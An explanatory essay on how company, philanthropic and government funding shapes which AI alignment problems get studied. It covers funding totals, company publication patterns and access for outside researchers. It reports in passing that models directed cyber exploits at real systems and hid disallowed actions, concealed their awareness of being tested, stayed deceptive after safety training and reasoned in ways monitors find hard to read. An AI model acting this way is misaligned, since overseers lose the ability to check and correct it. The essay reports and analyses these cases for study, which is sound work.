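# Public and industry funding of AI alignment research, and how funders shape what gets studied

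## What alignment research is, who pays for it, and why the payer could matter

AI alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people overseeing them. It began in the 2000s as a small branch of philosophy and mathematics, and now consists mostly of experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. AI companies probably pay for the largest part of it. Philanthropists, many of whom made their fortunes in technology, pay for most of the rest, and governments have contributed smaller amounts since about 2023. The field's funder mix, meaning the shares of its money that come from companies, philanthropy and government, matters if different funders would choose different problems, and who gains from a solution varies a good deal between alignment problems.

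A company that sells a chatbot needs it to answer the question the customer asked, without insults or invented refund policies. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the chatbot until its answers score well with the second model. Improvements reach the product quickly, and customers pay for them.

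RLHF becomes unreliable when the people comparing answers can't tell which one is better. If a model writes a 50,000-line program and the reviewer prefers the version that looks cleaner, training strengthens whatever looks right to the reviewer, whether or not it is right. A system with aims its developers never intended could pass review by hiding them. Researchers call the search for better supervision scalable oversight. Some researchers have one model criticise another's work in front of a human judge, while others try to read a model's internal computations directly, which is known as interpretability. Part of this work improves current products, but its main purpose is to prevent failures in systems more capable than today's, and the worst of those failures would harm everyone.

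Harm can also arise when every system follows its instructions. Suppose a hundred retailers each ask an AI agent to set prices for maximum profit. The agents learn that undercutting brings retaliation, so prices settle well above the competitive level, although no retailer asked for a cartel. No company has a customer who would pay to fix this. The problem counts as alignment under the definition above because the developers and users mostly did not intend the combined result, though some researchers would classify it under the broader field of AI safety.

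### Why a company would pay for too little

The standard argument that private funders underinvest in research comes from two economists. Richard Nelson (1959), in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, observed that basic research often proves useful in fields nobody had in mind when the work began. A company with a narrow range of products can't use most of what it discovers, while other firms can use it as soon as they learn of it. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, added that research is risky and that knowledge is hard to sell. A buyer can't judge what a discovery is worth without seeing it, and after seeing it no longer needs to pay. Patents help with this, but because a discovery costs almost nothing to reuse, charging for it needlessly shuts out people who could have benefited.

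Most of the argument depends on two concepts. Appropriability is the share of a discovery's benefit that its funder can keep. Spillover is benefit that goes to people who did not pay.

In an invented example, project A costs $10m and produces $50m in benefits, spread across all AI developers and the public. The company that pays for it gets $5m of those benefits. Project B also costs $10m and produces only $15m in benefits, but the company gets $12m of them. A company that looks only at profit would fund B, which earns it $2m, over A, which loses it $5m. Yet A would leave the world $40m better off, compared with $5m for B. If five companies each stood to gain $5m from A, they could pay $2m each and all profit, but each would profit more if the other four paid.

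A long commercialisation lag, the time between starting a research project and earning money from it, makes this worse. If the $12m from project B arrived after ten years, a company that discounts future income at 10 percent a year would value it at about $4.6m today and would drop B as well.

Teaching a chatbot to follow instructions looks a lot like B with a short lag, while preventing harm from interacting systems looks like A. Oversight of more capable systems falls somewhere in between. Its exact position is disputable, since a company selling autonomous agents has commercial reasons to know what those agents are doing.

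Venture investments offer a rough check on Nelson and Arrow's reasoning, because venture investors need a return. A dataset of 323 events in the history of AI safety, posted in July 2026 and covering 2005 to mid-2026, lists five venture investments in safety start-ups, worth about $268m in total. About $218m went to four firms that sell security or testing products for AI systems (Protect AI, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan and Lakera), and the other $50m went to Goodfire, an interpretability company. None of the five works mainly on how AI systems with different owners affect one another. Five deals are not much evidence, but they fit that reasoning.

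The argument is weaker for alignment than for a field like particle physics. A handful of companies dominate frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, and a company with a third of the market keeps far more of the benefit of its research than one with a hundredth. Nelson himself thought that large firms with many product lines had the best reasons to fund basic research. A developer also loses customers if its model does something terrible. And many people at these companies care about safety for reasons other than profit, which is partly why the companies publish research that their rivals can read.

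A company can't lose more than it is worth. If an accident would cost society $10 trillion, a company worth $1 trillion has at most a tenth of society's financial incentive to prevent it. So even well-run companies probably underinvest most in preventing the most extreme risks.

Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that aren't governed by profit and loss, would have to finance some research. Philanthropies fit that description. They don't need to capture the returns from the research they fund, though they bring their own beliefs about which problems matter.

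### How much, and on what

Most public argument about alignment funding concerns how much anyone spends. Gan (2026) cites two well-known benchmarks in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing capacity it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems over four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

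Gan's own model is an example of reasoning about level. A company divides its computing capacity ("compute") between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. More compute for safety therefore means slower progress or worse service, even for a company that wants to be careful. Safety research adds to a single stock of knowledge, which reduces every later danger by the same proportion. The baseline assumes diminishing returns, with a doubling of safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeding up learning by about a fifth, but nobody has measured this effect.

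The model treats safety knowledge as a single stock, so it makes no difference which safety problem the compute goes to. In practice, it could make a large difference. A company could double its safety budget but spend all the new money on instruction-following and none on the study of interacting systems. The level of funding would rise, and its direction, meaning the choice of problems, would tilt further towards the product. Nelson and Arrow wrote mainly about level, but their argument also applies to direction, because appropriability (how much of the benefit a funder can capture) varies from one problem to the next.

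A funder can influence the direction of research without telling any researcher what to conclude. The obvious way is to choose projects. A company sets its teams' priorities, and a foundation or ministry calls for proposals and picks among them. Hiring also influences what gets studied, but more slowly. If companies pay several times a university salary for people who can improve the training of chatbots, doctoral students will learn to do that, including those who never join a company.

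Control over access to models and data probably matters more in alignment than in most fields, because a few companies own the models being studied. Alignment researchers who don't work for a frontier company can generally query a commercial model and read its answers. To examine its training data, unfinished versions or internal computations, they need the owner's permission. Otherwise they must work on models that developers have released for anyone to download. As a result, it is mostly frontier company employees who can study questions that require access to a frontier model's internals.

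Funders can also shape the field by selecting researchers who already agree with them. Suppose a foundation believes that the main danger is deception by a single powerful system, and funds researchers who believe the same. Nobody changes an opinion under pressure, but after ten years the researchers with laboratories, students and seats on review panels are mostly those whose sincere views matched the foundation's. If asked whether money had influenced their work, they would truthfully say no. This selection also makes the effect of funding hard to measure. When company-funded researchers study questions that suit the company, the money may have changed what they study, or it may have gone to people who were going to study those questions anyway.

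All of these can lead to agenda capture, in which a funder's interests decide which questions researchers study, even if every finding they publish is sound. Outcome bias is a separate failure, in which the question is already fixed but the results or conclusions lean towards the sponsor's interest. A drug company that pays for twenty careful trials of its pill and none of exercise has captured the agenda. If it tests the pill against too low a dose of a competitor's drug, the outcome is biased. In alignment, a developer would capture the agenda by publishing excellent work on making its chatbot refuse dangerous requests but nothing on how its agents behave among other companies' agents. Reporting that a model is safe because it passed a test the developer knew to be easy would be outcome bias.

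Outcome bias and agenda capture call for different remedies. Replication, open data and preregistered plans all help against outcome bias, but they don't get neglected questions studied. Somebody with different interests has to pay for that work. Agenda capture is also much harder to document. Researchers can detect outcome bias by comparing sponsored and independent studies of the same question, but to detect agenda capture they need some independent idea of what would otherwise have been studied.

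### The money from 2024 to 2026

Funders rarely report alignment spending separately. They usually combine it with spending on testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting models from theft and misuse, and training new researchers, so nearly every available total overstates spending on alignment itself.

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and gets its money mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to its announcement *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168m in 2024 and $351m in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (bringing people and organisations into the field), and is on track to commit more than $1bn in 2026. It committed $352m in August 2026 alone. Recipients will spend some of this money over several years. The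 announcement includes $160m for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and more than $70m over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control. Those two grants make up somewhat less than a quarter of the total expected for 2026. The full share for alignment must be higher, but it is hard to guess by how much.

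Other philanthropic funders give less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave about $35m in 2025. The adviser Longview Philanthropy directed over $60m that year, and the Swiss foundation Macroscopic plans to give up to $100m in 2026. Their causes include AI policy and, in Macroscopic's case, animal welfare. Some money passes through two funders and appears in both their totals.

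Among governments, Britain has the largest dedicated institution. Its science ministry budgeted £66m for the AI Security Institute in the financial year 2025/26 and £60m a year from then until 2029/30, with the stated aim of maintaining current operations (DSIT, 2025). The UK Space Agency's 2025/26 budget is ten times as large. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the institute's job as studying the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI, and developing and testing ways to reduce the risks. The institute's alignment work is one part of that job and includes a grant scheme called the Alignment Project. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funder of high-risk research, has put £59m into a programme called Safeguarded AI. Canada has promised its institute C$50m over five years, and Australia has promised A$29.9m over four.

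How much public money adds to alignment research depends on how private funders and researchers respond. It may cause crowding out, where it displaces private money or only bids up the pay of the same researchers, or crowding in, where it leads private funders to spend more than they otherwise would. DSIT estimates that each £1 of British public R&D leads to an average of £2 in extra private R&D, which would be strong crowding in. But that average covers every field of science and may not apply to alignment, which has so few experienced researchers.

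Company spending is the hardest to determine. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers disclose how they divide their compute, and gave a snapshot of the company's own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D from 13 to 20 July. The figure depends on what the company counts as safety. Park (2026) explains in the Korean-language *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* that, to check it, an outsider would need the category definitions and would have to rerun the sorting software on a random sample of the work.

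A very rough conversion into dollars is possible. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10bn on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40bn at an annual rate. From the company's accounts, Gan puts paying customers' share of compute spending at no more than 27 to 38 percent. The rest covers R&D, free users and other internal work. If R&D takes half of all compute, safety's 6 percent share of R&D compute costs $1.2bn a year. If R&D takes 30 to 70 percent, the figure is $0.7bn to $1.7bn. The estimate extrapolates from one week and leaves out salaries, so it could easily be off by a factor of two, but it suggests that a single company's safety compute costs about as much as everything Coefficient Giving will commit to AI safety this year.

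| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168m | $351m | over $1bn (on track) | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding; commitments, some for several years |
| Other philanthropy | Survival and Flourishing Fund $24m | Survival and Flourishing Fund $35m; Longview over $60m | Survival and Flourishing Fund $20m to $40m; Macroscopic up to $100m (both planned) | AI risk in general, including policy; some double counting |
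| UK AI Security Institute | no figure here | £66m (about $86m) | £60m (about $78m) | The whole institute: testing, security and alignment; financial years from April |
| Other government programmes | ARIA £59m; Canada C$50m over five years | Australia A$29.9m over four years | continuing from earlier budgets | Full budgets, under the year of announcement; largely testing in Canada and Australia |
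| Anthropic | no figure | no figure | perhaps $0.7bn to $1.7bn a year | Compute for all safety work, extrapolated from one week; no salaries |

Not all company spending on safety is research, either. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports OpenAI's estimate of the extra compute its new monitoring needs. That is a large amount, but it is used to watch systems in operation rather than to do research. Safety work looks smaller when measured by headcount. The Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reckoned that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.

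According to the 323-event dataset, government money "quietly overtook philanthropy around 2023". This is plausible for 2023 itself. Britain announced £100m that year for the taskforce that became its institute, while the dataset records about $46m from Open Philanthropy and $42m from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

After 2023 the claim doesn't hold up. All the government grants and budgets in the dataset, for every year and every country, add up to about $339m, which is less than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 alone. Much of the disagreement comes from what each side of the comparison includes. For 2024 the dataset credits Open Philanthropy with about $28m, for technical safety only, against the $168m that the funder reports with security and fieldbuilding included. Government institutes, by contrast, enter with their whole budgets, security and testing included, and several years'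 money at once. Measured on the same broad basis, philanthropy was ahead in 2025, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving's commitments are more than ten times the British institute's budget. (Governments also support alignment through ordinary university grants that carry no such label, and these are missing from both counts. They would have to be very large to change the result.)

The dataset is more useful for showing which topics get funded. It contains no grants for evaluations, the testing of models for dangerous abilities, from before 2024. By the end of 2025 such grants totalled about $97m, of which some $76m came from public bodies in Canada, Australia, the European Union and the United States. Interpretability received only about $1m in grants over the whole period, although the number of papers on it rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Much of that work is done inside companies, whose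 spending on salaries isn't counted as grants. Governments seem to pay for testing and companies for understanding their own models, as one might expect from their needs. Part of this pattern comes from the way the dataset classifies spending, though, because it counts the institutes' entire budgets as evaluations, whatever their staff worked on.

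## What AI companies publish on safety and what they leave out

Companies seldom break down their safety budgets by topic, but outsiders can count the research papers they publish. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Fifty were about human feedback or interpretability. None was mainly about how AI systems affect one another, the kind of problem that Nelson's and Arrow's reasoning suggests companies will neglect.

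### What the papers are about

Delaney and colleagues searched the three companies' websites and a preprint server. They included papers that were on a company's website or whose first author worked at one of the companies. They assigned each paper to the best-fitting of 11 categories by reading its title and abstract, and used a language model as a check. In September 2024 they corrected their results because faulty code had dropped some relevant papers. The study covers somewhat more than alignment, since it includes research on preventing deliberate misuse of models.

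| Category | Papers | Aim of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 31 | Training models on people's judgements, including where people struggle to judge |
| Interpretability | 19 | Explaining a model's internal computations |
| Robustness | 10 | Keeping models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Measuring and reducing attempts to gain power or resources |
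| Honesty | 3 | Getting models to report their beliefs and reasoning accurately |
| Safety by design | 2 | Finding alternatives to current methods that allow stronger guarantees |
| Unlearning | 2 | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | Building simple examples of bad behaviour in order to study it |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Preventing harm from interactions between AI systems |
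| Control | 0 | Limiting the damage a misaligned model can do |

To explain the pattern, Delaney and colleagues asked whether research in each category would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Human feedback does well on all three, because RLHF makes chatbots more useful and less likely to offend. The same category also contains work with no near-term benefit to companies, such as debates between AI systems before a human judge. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to concentrate on the work that would benefit them soon, but a count of 31 papers can't show how far they did so.

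AI companies give multi-agent safety little attention mainly because blame is hard to assign. When one company's chatbot causes harm, it is clear who built it, but when harm comes from interactions among five companies' agents, customers and regulators can't easily tell who should have prevented it. As a result, no single company's reputation or legal position depends much on the research.

Commercial incentives explain interpretability research less well, because most customers never notice it. It may help with hiring, and understanding a model better could eventually help a company improve it. But Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suspected that the company's history and values explained more than commercial incentives did. They left values out of their analysis, although reducing large-scale risks from AI was an important motive in the founding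 of all three companies.

The areas where the search found no papers are less neglected than that result implies. DeepMind had already developed Melting Pot, a set of simulated environments for testing whether AI agents cooperate, but the search missed it, partly because the title contained none of the search's keywords. Senior figures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind also sat on the board of a non-profit that funds multi-agent research. Robustness research is probably undercounted too, because publishing a defence can help attackers get around it.

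### What companies have published since 2024

Delaney and colleagues used their analysis of incentives to predict where company research would go. They expected somewhat more work on control, honesty, power-seeking and unlearning. They did not expect companies to become much more interested in deliberately misaligned test models, multi-agent safety or safety by design, and thought these areas might progress slowly without support from governments, philanthropists or universities.

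Delaney and colleagues' prediction that companies would be wary of work on test models looks wrong, at least for Anthropic. Researchers build these models to study worrying behaviour that may be rare or absent in ordinary models, and call them model organisms, after the mice that biologists study in place of people. In one early experiment, models trained to be deceptive generally stayed deceptive after safety training. Delaney and colleagues thought that news of a purposely deceptive model could alarm the public, and that a company that had documented a danger might be easier to sue for negligence later.

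*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic researchers tested on an intentionally misaligned model. To build the tool, they train two copies of a model, one to describe the model's internal activity in words and the other to rebuild that activity from the description alone. If the rebuilt activity is close to the original, the description has probably captured much of what was there. To find out whether the tool helps an investigator, the researchers had AI agents work out what was wrong with the misaligned model. Agents with the tool outperformed the alternatives and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The researchers also used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output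 did not mention this.

A company that audits its products needs something to test the audit on, and a misaligned test model is useful for this because the researchers know what the audit should find. Delaney and colleagues seem to have missed this incentive. They did allow that Anthropic might be an exception, since it had pioneered the method and might continue regardless of incentives. An example from OpenAI or Google DeepMind would be stronger evidence against their view.

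Anthropic has also been more willing than one might expect to publish work that could bring it bad publicity. Its *Alignment* team's page lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions by Claude during testing and internal use, and an assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents. Once an incident is public, or likely to become so, explaining it may protect a company's reputation better than silence.

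The predictions about power-seeking and control have held up better. Delaney and colleagues thought companies would take more interest in power-seeking once models started to behave badly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other models have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. It says Anthropic's interpretability team has put significant effort into finding out why. The team also works on monitors to catch misbehaviour as it happens, which is close to what control researchers had proposed.

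There is less evidence on multi-agent safety. At the start of December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed seven teams, none devoted to interactions between AI systems. One of them could still be doing this work, and the list doesn't cover Google DeepMind, which had a team for game theory and multi-agent research in 2024. Delaney and colleagues also saw a commercial reason for the topic to grow, because companies that sell agents need them to deal safely with other systems. That reason is strongest when one company runs all the agents and keeps the benefit, and much weaker when a customer's agent bargains with a rival's.

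### Before and after release

Companies may also publish more on some stages of a product's life than on others. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, picked out 1,178 on safety or reliability with the help of a language model, and sorted these into eight kinds. They divided credit for each paper by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

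On this measure, safety and reliability made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16 percent) than of the universities' (12 percent). The two groups differed mainly in their choice of topics. Companies concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release, whereas research on bias and unfair treatment was far more prominent at universities. Part of this is good news for anyone who wants more alignment research, but Strauss and colleagues complain that companies study the model in the laboratory and neglect what happens when millions of people use it.

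Researchers measured this neglect by searching titles and abstracts for words connected with eight high-risk areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. The search matched about 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4 percent of the companies' output and 6 percent of the universities'.

That small difference combines two larger ones that run in opposite directions. On misinformation, companies published 8 papers and universities 53, or about 0.5 percent of company output against 1.5 percent of university output. The gap for medicine is nearly as large. On accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, companies published 24 papers and universities 28, or 1.6 percent against 0.8 percent. Without accuracy, the totals are roughly 3 percent for companies and 5 percent for universities. Customers notice invented facts and will pay to have fewer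 of them, while misinformation mostly hurts people who aren't the company's customers. This looks like the pattern one would expect if companies favored research whose benefits they could capture.

However, the numbers are very small and the search was crude. A paper counted as medical if it mentioned hospitals, clinicians or health insurance. Only about a quarter of the medical papers, and fewer than a fifth of those on finance, were classified as safety research. On persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour, where companies might seem to have the most to hide, both groups' shares were about 0.4 percent. The sample had no papers from either group on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

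The sample also leaves out system cards, the reports on testing that developers publish alongside new models. A company that put most of its safety findings in those would appear to publish very little. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website either. (Three foundations paid for the study, and its lead authors work at the AI Disclosures Project. They recommend that companies disclose more about deployed systems, so one could ask about their choice of question too.)

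The practical point Strauss and colleagues make about data is stronger. Companies hold the logs of how people use their models, reports of failures and the results of internal tests. Outsiders mostly depend on press reports of incidents and the few available collections of conversations. As a result, the people best placed to study harm after release have a financial reason not to publicise it. Strauss and colleagues propose giving vetted researchers access to usage records, with legal protection for both the researchers and the companies.

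Anthropic has moved some way toward studying the effects of its products after release since their data ended. The page for its Societal Impacts team describes a study of what nearly 81,000 Claude users want and fear from AI, another of how autonomously AI agents work in practice, and a dataset for outside researchers. Of the 232 posts the company lists, 58 are about societal impacts or economics. These are posts rather than papers, and Anthropic still decides what data to release, but the claim that companies ignore the effects of their products after release no longer fits Anthropic well.

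### How much influence company papers have

Companies' choice of topics matters more if other researchers follow it, and company papers are widely cited. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers. Google DeepMind had more citations than the four leading universities combined. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. The true gap is probably larger, since the sample seems to omit OpenAI's main paper on RLHF, which had about 13,000 citations.

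Citation counts also vary with who funds the paper. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, with data up to 2022. It identified funders from the papers' acknowledgements, so the results cover company money that goes to outside researchers. Companies funded 4 percent of papers in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022. The median company-funded paper received 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with none.

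Some of Gnewuch and Ruas's comparisons overstate how much more company-funded papers are cited. They report that 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding. These figures match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h for which h papers have at least h citations each, so a company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, compared with 893 for a paper with other funding. Comparing the medians is fairer. Gnewuch and Ruas also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and take this to mean that funding type explains 13.3 percent of the variation in citations. That share is usually calculated by squaring the correlation, which gives less than 2 percent.

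They also conclude that company-funded research is insular and neglects older work, but both effects are slight. Company-funded papers cited one another about 2 percentage points more than average, a smaller preference for their own group than among papers with other funding or none. The works they cited were 4.79 years old on average, about three months newer than those cited in unfunded papers (5.03 years).

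High citation counts don't show that companies determine what other researchers study. For example, researchers on any topic cite PyTorch, Meta's machine-learning library, because they use it. The data also cover AI in general and end in 2022, so they can't show whether alignment researchers choose topics based on what companies publish.

### Two decisions about long-term research

Paper counts combine thousands of separate choices. In two cases, companies moved away from long-term safety research and gave their reasons.

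In July 2023, OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control systems far more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's compute. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen unnamed sources who said the team never received anything close to that amount and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra computing chips. One source added that OpenAI had never settled how to count the 20 percent, which might have meant 5 percent a year or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI could therefore have argued that most of the compute was still to come, but it did not reply to Kahn's questions.

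Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's long-term safety team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said instead that it was integrating the team's work more deeply with its research groups, a change that had begun weeks earlier. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman replied to Leike that they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn describes their approach as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe.

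Leike's complaint fits the economics of research that takes a long time to commercialise, since the same chips could earn money immediately by running a product. Office politics probably mattered too. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after Altman returned, though another said the trouble dated from the beginning. Altman and Brockman may also have believed that researchers learn more from existing models than from theories about later ones. Each of these motives would have led to much the same decision.

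OpenAI has continued to reorganise its safety work. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had in July disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. A merger like this can bring safety researchers closer to the people who train the models, but it can also leave long-term safety without a manager whose budget depends on it.

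Anthropic's interpretability team stayed open but changed its focus. Its main aim had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components and describing how the components work together. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that over the previous year the team had shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with some basic research on how models think and generalise.

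The main reason given is that models are getting harder to supervise from the outside. Developers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes down before answering, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at reasoning this way, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitoring a model's internal activity could reveal reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Lindsey also says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text is going better, according to Lindsey, and supports monitors that Anthropic already runs, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

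Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems the team can solve directly, with experiments to measure progress. The team had also posted negative results on practical tasks from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting a model's activity into separate concepts.

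Two rival teams reached the same view, which suggests that their research findings influenced it. A short time horizon also doesn't have to come from a desire for profit. A researcher who expects dangerous systems within two years has good reason to prefer work that produces results in 18 months, whoever funds it. But both teams work for companies that need monitors for their own products. A university group with the same disappointing results might have continued for another decade, because nobody was waiting for it to deliver a tool. Whatever the motive, two of the best-equipped teams in the field now put less effort into explaining models completely. If that work is still worth pursuing, other funders will have to provide more of the money.

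### Whether money explains the choice of topics

AI companies have a strong case that commercial funding is good for alignment research. A model that ignores instructions or makes up facts is hard to sell, so its developer has an immediate reason to fix problems that a charity would otherwise have to pay to solve. Work on human feedback is a good example, because the technique that made chatbots commercially useful came out of safety research.

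Much of the most informative work also has to happen inside a company. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic's researchers could look for hidden awareness of testing because they had access to the model's internal activity. They can also try a monitor on real misbehaviour and change how the company trains its next model.

Many of the people doing this work care about more than the product. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. The post began as a document for colleagues, which suggests that discussing such worries is normal inside the company. Leike joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes leaving the funder now called Coefficient Giving after more than six years to help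 design Claude's character.

Moves like Carlsmith's can also make it harder to tell how much money affects what companies publish. If people who already see the model itself as the main danger join the companies that build models, company papers will concentrate on alignment and testing before release even without pressure from managers. Strauss and colleagues give two explanations for the pattern they found, but their paper counts can't separate them. One is commercial incentives. The other is a philosophy that emphasises unlikely but catastrophic risks, which they think has also spread to universities.

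Companies and universities would probably study different things even if they had the same funder. Universities have medical schools and social scientists, while companies have frontier models and the chips to run them. Economic theory also suggests that some projects should begin in universities and move to companies as they get closer to use. Universities aren't a neutral baseline either, because academics need grants and publishable results. If misinformation makes up three times as large a share of university papers as of company papers, the reason could as easily be that foundations like to fund the topic as that companies avoid it.

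Stronger evidence would come from following the same researchers before and after their funding changed, or from tracking a topic after a company suddenly gains a reason to study it. Research on misaligned test models is a small example of the second kind. The topic had looked commercially unattractive in 2024, but Anthropic found such models useful for checking its auditing tools, and the topic became part of how it evaluates its products.

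A government or foundation choosing what to support needs to guess whether a neglected topic will stay neglected, though it may not need to know why. If companies avoid multi-agent safety because nobody can be blamed when things go wrong, a change in liability law might get them to study it. But if their researchers find other problems more important, a new law would probably do little, and someone would have to pay outside researchers to do the work.

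## Company grants, fellowships and model access for outside researchers

AI companies also support some outside researchers with money, computing credits and access to models. This support could either fill gaps in the companies' own research or spread their priorities further. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers and found programmes to fund outside safety research at only three: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

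Companies influence research mainly by choosing which projects to fund. A recipient who hopes for a second grant or a job also has reason to stay close to the company's list of topics.

Computing credits are more restrictive than cash grants because recipients can spend them only on the company's own service, not on living costs such as rent. Credits for querying a chatbot suit research based on asking it questions and reading its answers. Credits for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new examples) suit research on the effects of that training.

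Access to a model determines which questions a researcher can answer. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that rigorous testing often requires the numerical scores behind a model's answers, a copy of the model from before its safety training, and a version that won't change during the study. Companies rarely provide these for proprietary models.

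### One question, with and without access

Suppose two researchers, Ana and Ben, want to know whether a frontier model behaves better when it suspects a test. Ana has $1,000 in credits for querying the frontier model, and some open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. Ben can examine the frontier model's internals. (The numbers below are invented.)

Ana writes requests that tempt the model to break a rule. Each comes in two versions, one that is obviously a test and one that looks like ordinary work. The model breaks the rule in 2 percent of the obvious tests and 3 percent of the realistic ones. Ana would need about 3,800 runs of each version to have a good chance of telling such a small gap from luck. At $1 a run, her credits pay for 1,000 runs in total. More credits wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the model may have recognised the realistic versions as tests too.

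Ben records the model's internal activity on both versions and looks for a pattern that appears when the model suspects a test. He then suppresses that pattern while the model works. If rule-breaking rises to 12 percent, and suppressing other patterns of the same size has no such effect, the good behaviour probably depended on the model suspecting a test. Ben can repeat the experiment on copies saved during training to find out when the pattern appeared.

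Ana could do all of Ben's work on an open-weight model, and might even invent his method, but she couldn't show that the result holds for the frontier model. Although the company never asked her to change her topic, its control of access gives her good reason to switch to a question that open-weight models can answer, such as how fine-tuning changes a model's ability to recognise tests.

Few outside researchers get deeper access to companies' models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic reserves it for "a very limited number of pre-deployment testing partnerships", and OpenAI has a similar policy. Some developers with no grant programme give outsiders more to work with. DeepSeek, for instance, releases its models' weights and copies saved partway through training.

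### The main programmes

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In October 2023 they and several philanthropic partners, including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences, created the AI Safety Fund with a little over $10m. A joint fund lets companies split the cost of research that each might otherwise leave to the others. For example, every frontier developer needs to know whether its models could help malicious people do dangerous work with viruses, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a test for this that came out of the fund.

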